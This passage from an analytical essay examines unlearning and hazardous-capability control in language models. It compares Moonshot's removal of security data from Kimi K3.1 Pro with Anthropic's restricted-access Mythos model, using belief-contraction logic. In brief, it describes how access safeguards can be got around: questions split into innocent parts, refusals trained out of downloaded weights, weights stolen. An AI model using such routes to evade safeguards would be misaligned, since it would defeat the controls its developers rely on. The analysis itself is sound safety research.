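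Even with these doubts, the experiment counts against equating representations with atoms. All six models were trained on the same articles. Any list of atoms we choose for the facts in Wikipedia is the same for every model, as is its division into parts that share no atoms. Yet the damage differed by a factor of four. Entanglement must therefore depend on how a model learned the facts as well as on the facts themselves. Kale and Harris's results support this. "Automation" was among the concepts that three of their four methods separated best in a small Qwen model, but among those that all four separated worst in Llama.

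Unlearning can also damage facts that share no atom with the target. When Shkabrii and colleagues used RMU to make a model forget the occupations of invented people, it also destroyed the model's knowledge of what those people had studied. The two facts about each person are separate atoms. If atoms were names and concepts instead of whole statements, the facts would share the person as an atom. That would bring logic closer to the network, but it is the approach of vocabulary removal, which loses far too much. In logic, sharing an atom only makes a loss possible, since Anna can give up "*p* and *q*" and keep *p*. In a network, shared representations make it harder, to varying degrees, for a given method to spare neighbouring facts.

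A better comparison for a network's representations may be one author's choice of atoms. For the two office assistants, that choice determined which beliefs Parikh's condition protected. Training seems to determine the equivalent for a model, without anyone writing it down. The table lists what each study used in place of atoms, what it protected and how it measured side effects.

| Study | In place of atoms | Protected | Cost | Target |
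|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Internal states at one layer | Wikipedia text | Lower MMLU scores | Sampled from papers and code |
| Kale and Harris | 68 concepts | Benign half of each pair | Less helpful answers | Sampled harmful answers |
| Marshall and colleagues | Themes and categories | 144 benign prompts | Benign prompts refused | Written themes, tested by sample |
| Lee and colleagues | Sentences with hazard scores | General chat and school science | Virology accuracy lost | Sampled, above a threshold |
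| *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning* | Directions in a layer | 95% of benign activity | Lower MMLU scores | Sampled passages |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Biology and other articles | All unrelated subjects | Higher loss on other text | Every article with a biology label |

Of the targets, the specialists' themes and the biology label come closest to a specification, but neither is a proposition that a model could derive from other propositions. None of these studies tests whether the hazardous knowledge still follows from the knowledge the study protected. WMDP can't settle this either because, as Li and colleagues note, a model might know all the pieces but lack the reasoning to combine them.

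An experiment could separate the loss that the logic of a subject requires from the loss that the unlearning method causes. Researchers could invent a subject with known rules, as Wu and colleagues did for families, and teach it to several models with different degrees of entanglement. The rules determine the minimal sets of facts that must be removed, so these sets would be the same for every model. Any further loss that rose with entanglement would come from the unlearning method, and developers would know how much of the damage a better method could avoid.

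## Released models: leaving material out of training and restricting access

Companies that release language models have to limit hazardous capabilities without waiting for experiments like that. They can leave the relevant material out of training, so that there is nothing to unlearn, or train on everything and restrict who may use the model. In late 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI left such material out of a model that anyone can download. The American company Anthropic restricted access to a model whose weights it has not released.

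### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over Kimi K3 to much more post-training, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. As this training grew, the model also got steadily better at breaking into software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this gain in hacking ability to security-related content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between the initial training and the reinforcement learning) and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

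It then measured the effect with its own test. Each task gives the model the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel or Node.js, a compiled copy, and a short hint. The program has a recently disclosed flaw, and its usual protections are on. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The table gives the scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

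| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

With the security material, the score rose by 57.2 percentage points from K3. Leaving it out prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the rise.

Even that estimate is uncertain. The four percentages match a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. If the test was that small (a multiple of 21 would also fit), the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. The rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

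### Whether the remaining skill follows from ordinary programming

If the two sources Moonshot identified accounted for the whole rise, removing both should have left the released model close to K3's score. Either the removal was far from complete, or the skill had another source.

Ordinary programming is the obvious candidate. To exploit a flaw, someone has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does in unusual conditions, write a small program, and keep correcting it until it works. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs. On this interpretation, the hacking score is an instance of the deductive-closure problem at the scale of training data. Moonshot removed the documents about *r* but kept those about *p* and *q*, and the model could still derive *r*. Here *r* follows from *p* and *q* in a looser sense than in logic, because a skill isn't a sentence and nobody has written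 down the rules for deriving it.

Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis fit this interpretation. The table gives some of the results that Franzen (2026) collected in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41% | 64% |
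| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 47% | 52% |

Security scores rose along with scores on long tasks using software tools, while expert knowledge and scientific programming improved only a little. One round of training produced all these changes, so they can't establish that programming skill caused the rise in security scores.

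There are at least four rival explanations. The most mundane is that the filter missed some of the material. A record of an ordinary bug fix often describes the flaw, so a filter that keeps general code will probably keep many such descriptions.

A more serious possibility is that K3 already had the knowledge. Moonshot removed material only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, and K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3, so it kept whatever that base had learned about security. K3 may have scored 33.3% because it couldn't finish long tasks, and general training could have fixed that without teaching the model anything about security. In that case, K3.1 Pro would not have needed to derive the removed knowledge.

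K3's score may also be a poor baseline. British and American government institutes found K3 well behind leading American models at offensive security tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. If so, 33.3% reflects an unusual weakness in K3 and is poor evidence of how capable general programming knowledge can make a model.

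Finally, the model may learn what it needs during the test. It has the source code, the hint and a copy of the program, and it can learn more about how the program behaves from every failed attempt. Anna would be in the same position if she had forgotten where the key was but could look around the house. No theory of contraction prevents that, since she would not be inferring *r* from the beliefs she kept.

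These explanations call for different remedies. A better filter would help if documents were missed, and filtering the initial training as well would help if K3 already had the knowledge. Neither would help much if the skill follows from ordinary programming. Researchers could test this by training several models from scratch without any security material and varying only the amount of ordinary code. If the models trained on more code were also better at hacking, the closure interpretation would be much more plausible.

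It would also be a problem for defining unlearning by the data to be removed, because even a model retrained without that data would keep most of the capability.

### What else the released model lost

To measure collateral loss, we would need to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on harmless tasks. Neither Constantin nor Maier reports such a comparison. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro's released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The released model programs well, but we can't tell from this score whether the version trained with the security material would have done better.

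Removing hacking ability from a model is most likely to hurt defensive security. In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so any loss in the model's ability to find flaws affects them as well as attackers. In a test that scores only successful attacks, that whole loss counts as a benefit.

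Regulators have trouble separating the two uses as well. In the same month, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. That distinction is reasonable for separate products, but it's much harder to apply to a single set of weights that can do both.

### A limit set by other companies' models

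Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. It did not set out to make the model incapable of hacking. According to Maier, the company says closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro.

This specification is very different from the AGM success postulate, which concerns only what the agent still believes after contraction. Moonshot's aim depends on what other models can do, so a developer could meet it without removing anything, by waiting for competitors to improve. The idea behind it is sensible, since what matters to the public is how much a release adds to what attackers can already get. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point in singling out the information that is hardest to discover.

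The weakness is that attackers may not yet have access to what other models can do. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. On three new ranges, K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to do about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither completed the hardest range. AISI had estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in offensive capability, and it thinks this gap has broadly held.

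So Moonshot can fairly say that it didn't push the frontier forward. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Most would-be attackers couldn't use it, and K3.1 Pro may have added a good deal to what they could do with the models available to them.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic leaves the knowledge in the model and controls its output. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released in November share the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

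The arrangement dates from June. In that version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when a user asked Fable about certain topics. Mythos was the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes the September versions as two configurations of one model.

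Restricting access doesn't remove knowledge from the weights, so it causes no collateral loss inside the model. A vaccine researcher with access to Mythos gets everything the model knows about viruses, including the facts that RMU would have damaged. A company that checks who its customers are can also try to help legitimate users without helping those who would misuse the same knowledge, which contraction can't do.

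Safeguards instead affect users when they catch a harmless question. Anthropic acknowledged in June that this sometimes happened and said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average could hide much higher rates in some subjects, just as MMLU hid the damage to virology in Yi-34B. If one session in fifty were about biology or security and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would be only 2%. A useful test would report the rate separately for harmless questions close to the boundary, as BioTIER does with refusals. Still, this kind of mistake is easier to repair than collateral loss, because the model keeps the knowledge and the company can adjust the safeguards or approve the researcher.

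Restricting access also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the weights has the full model. Restricting access therefore fails the AGM standard, as Token Inoculation does.

Restricting access has the closure problem too. Suppose a guard stops anyone from asking Anna where the key is. A visitor can still ask which box the key is in, come back later to ask where the box is, and put the two answers together. The earlier proof about protected beliefs also applies to the visitor. A guard who remembers previous visits can do better, but still has to recognise that the answers to two innocent questions would together reveal where the key is. Officials have to make the same kind of judgement about documents under the American rules on classifying compilations.

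### Why the restrictions don't carry over to downloadable weights

Anthropic can send a question to a weaker model because the question passes through its systems. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, and the company can't control which questions reach it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without an external filter and train it further to remove its learned refusals. As AISI notes, the developer can't recall the model after release.

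Checking customers doesn't help either, because one approved customer could pass the files to anyone. For open weights, a developer therefore has to change what the model itself can do. Leaving material out of training is one way to do this, and the effect lasts after the download until someone trains the model on similar material. Moonshot's comparison gives a rough idea of what an attacker could gain from such training. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, 9.5 percentage points more than the released model. If further training on security data could close that gap, the attacker would still gain little, because leaving the material out had reduced the model's ability so little.
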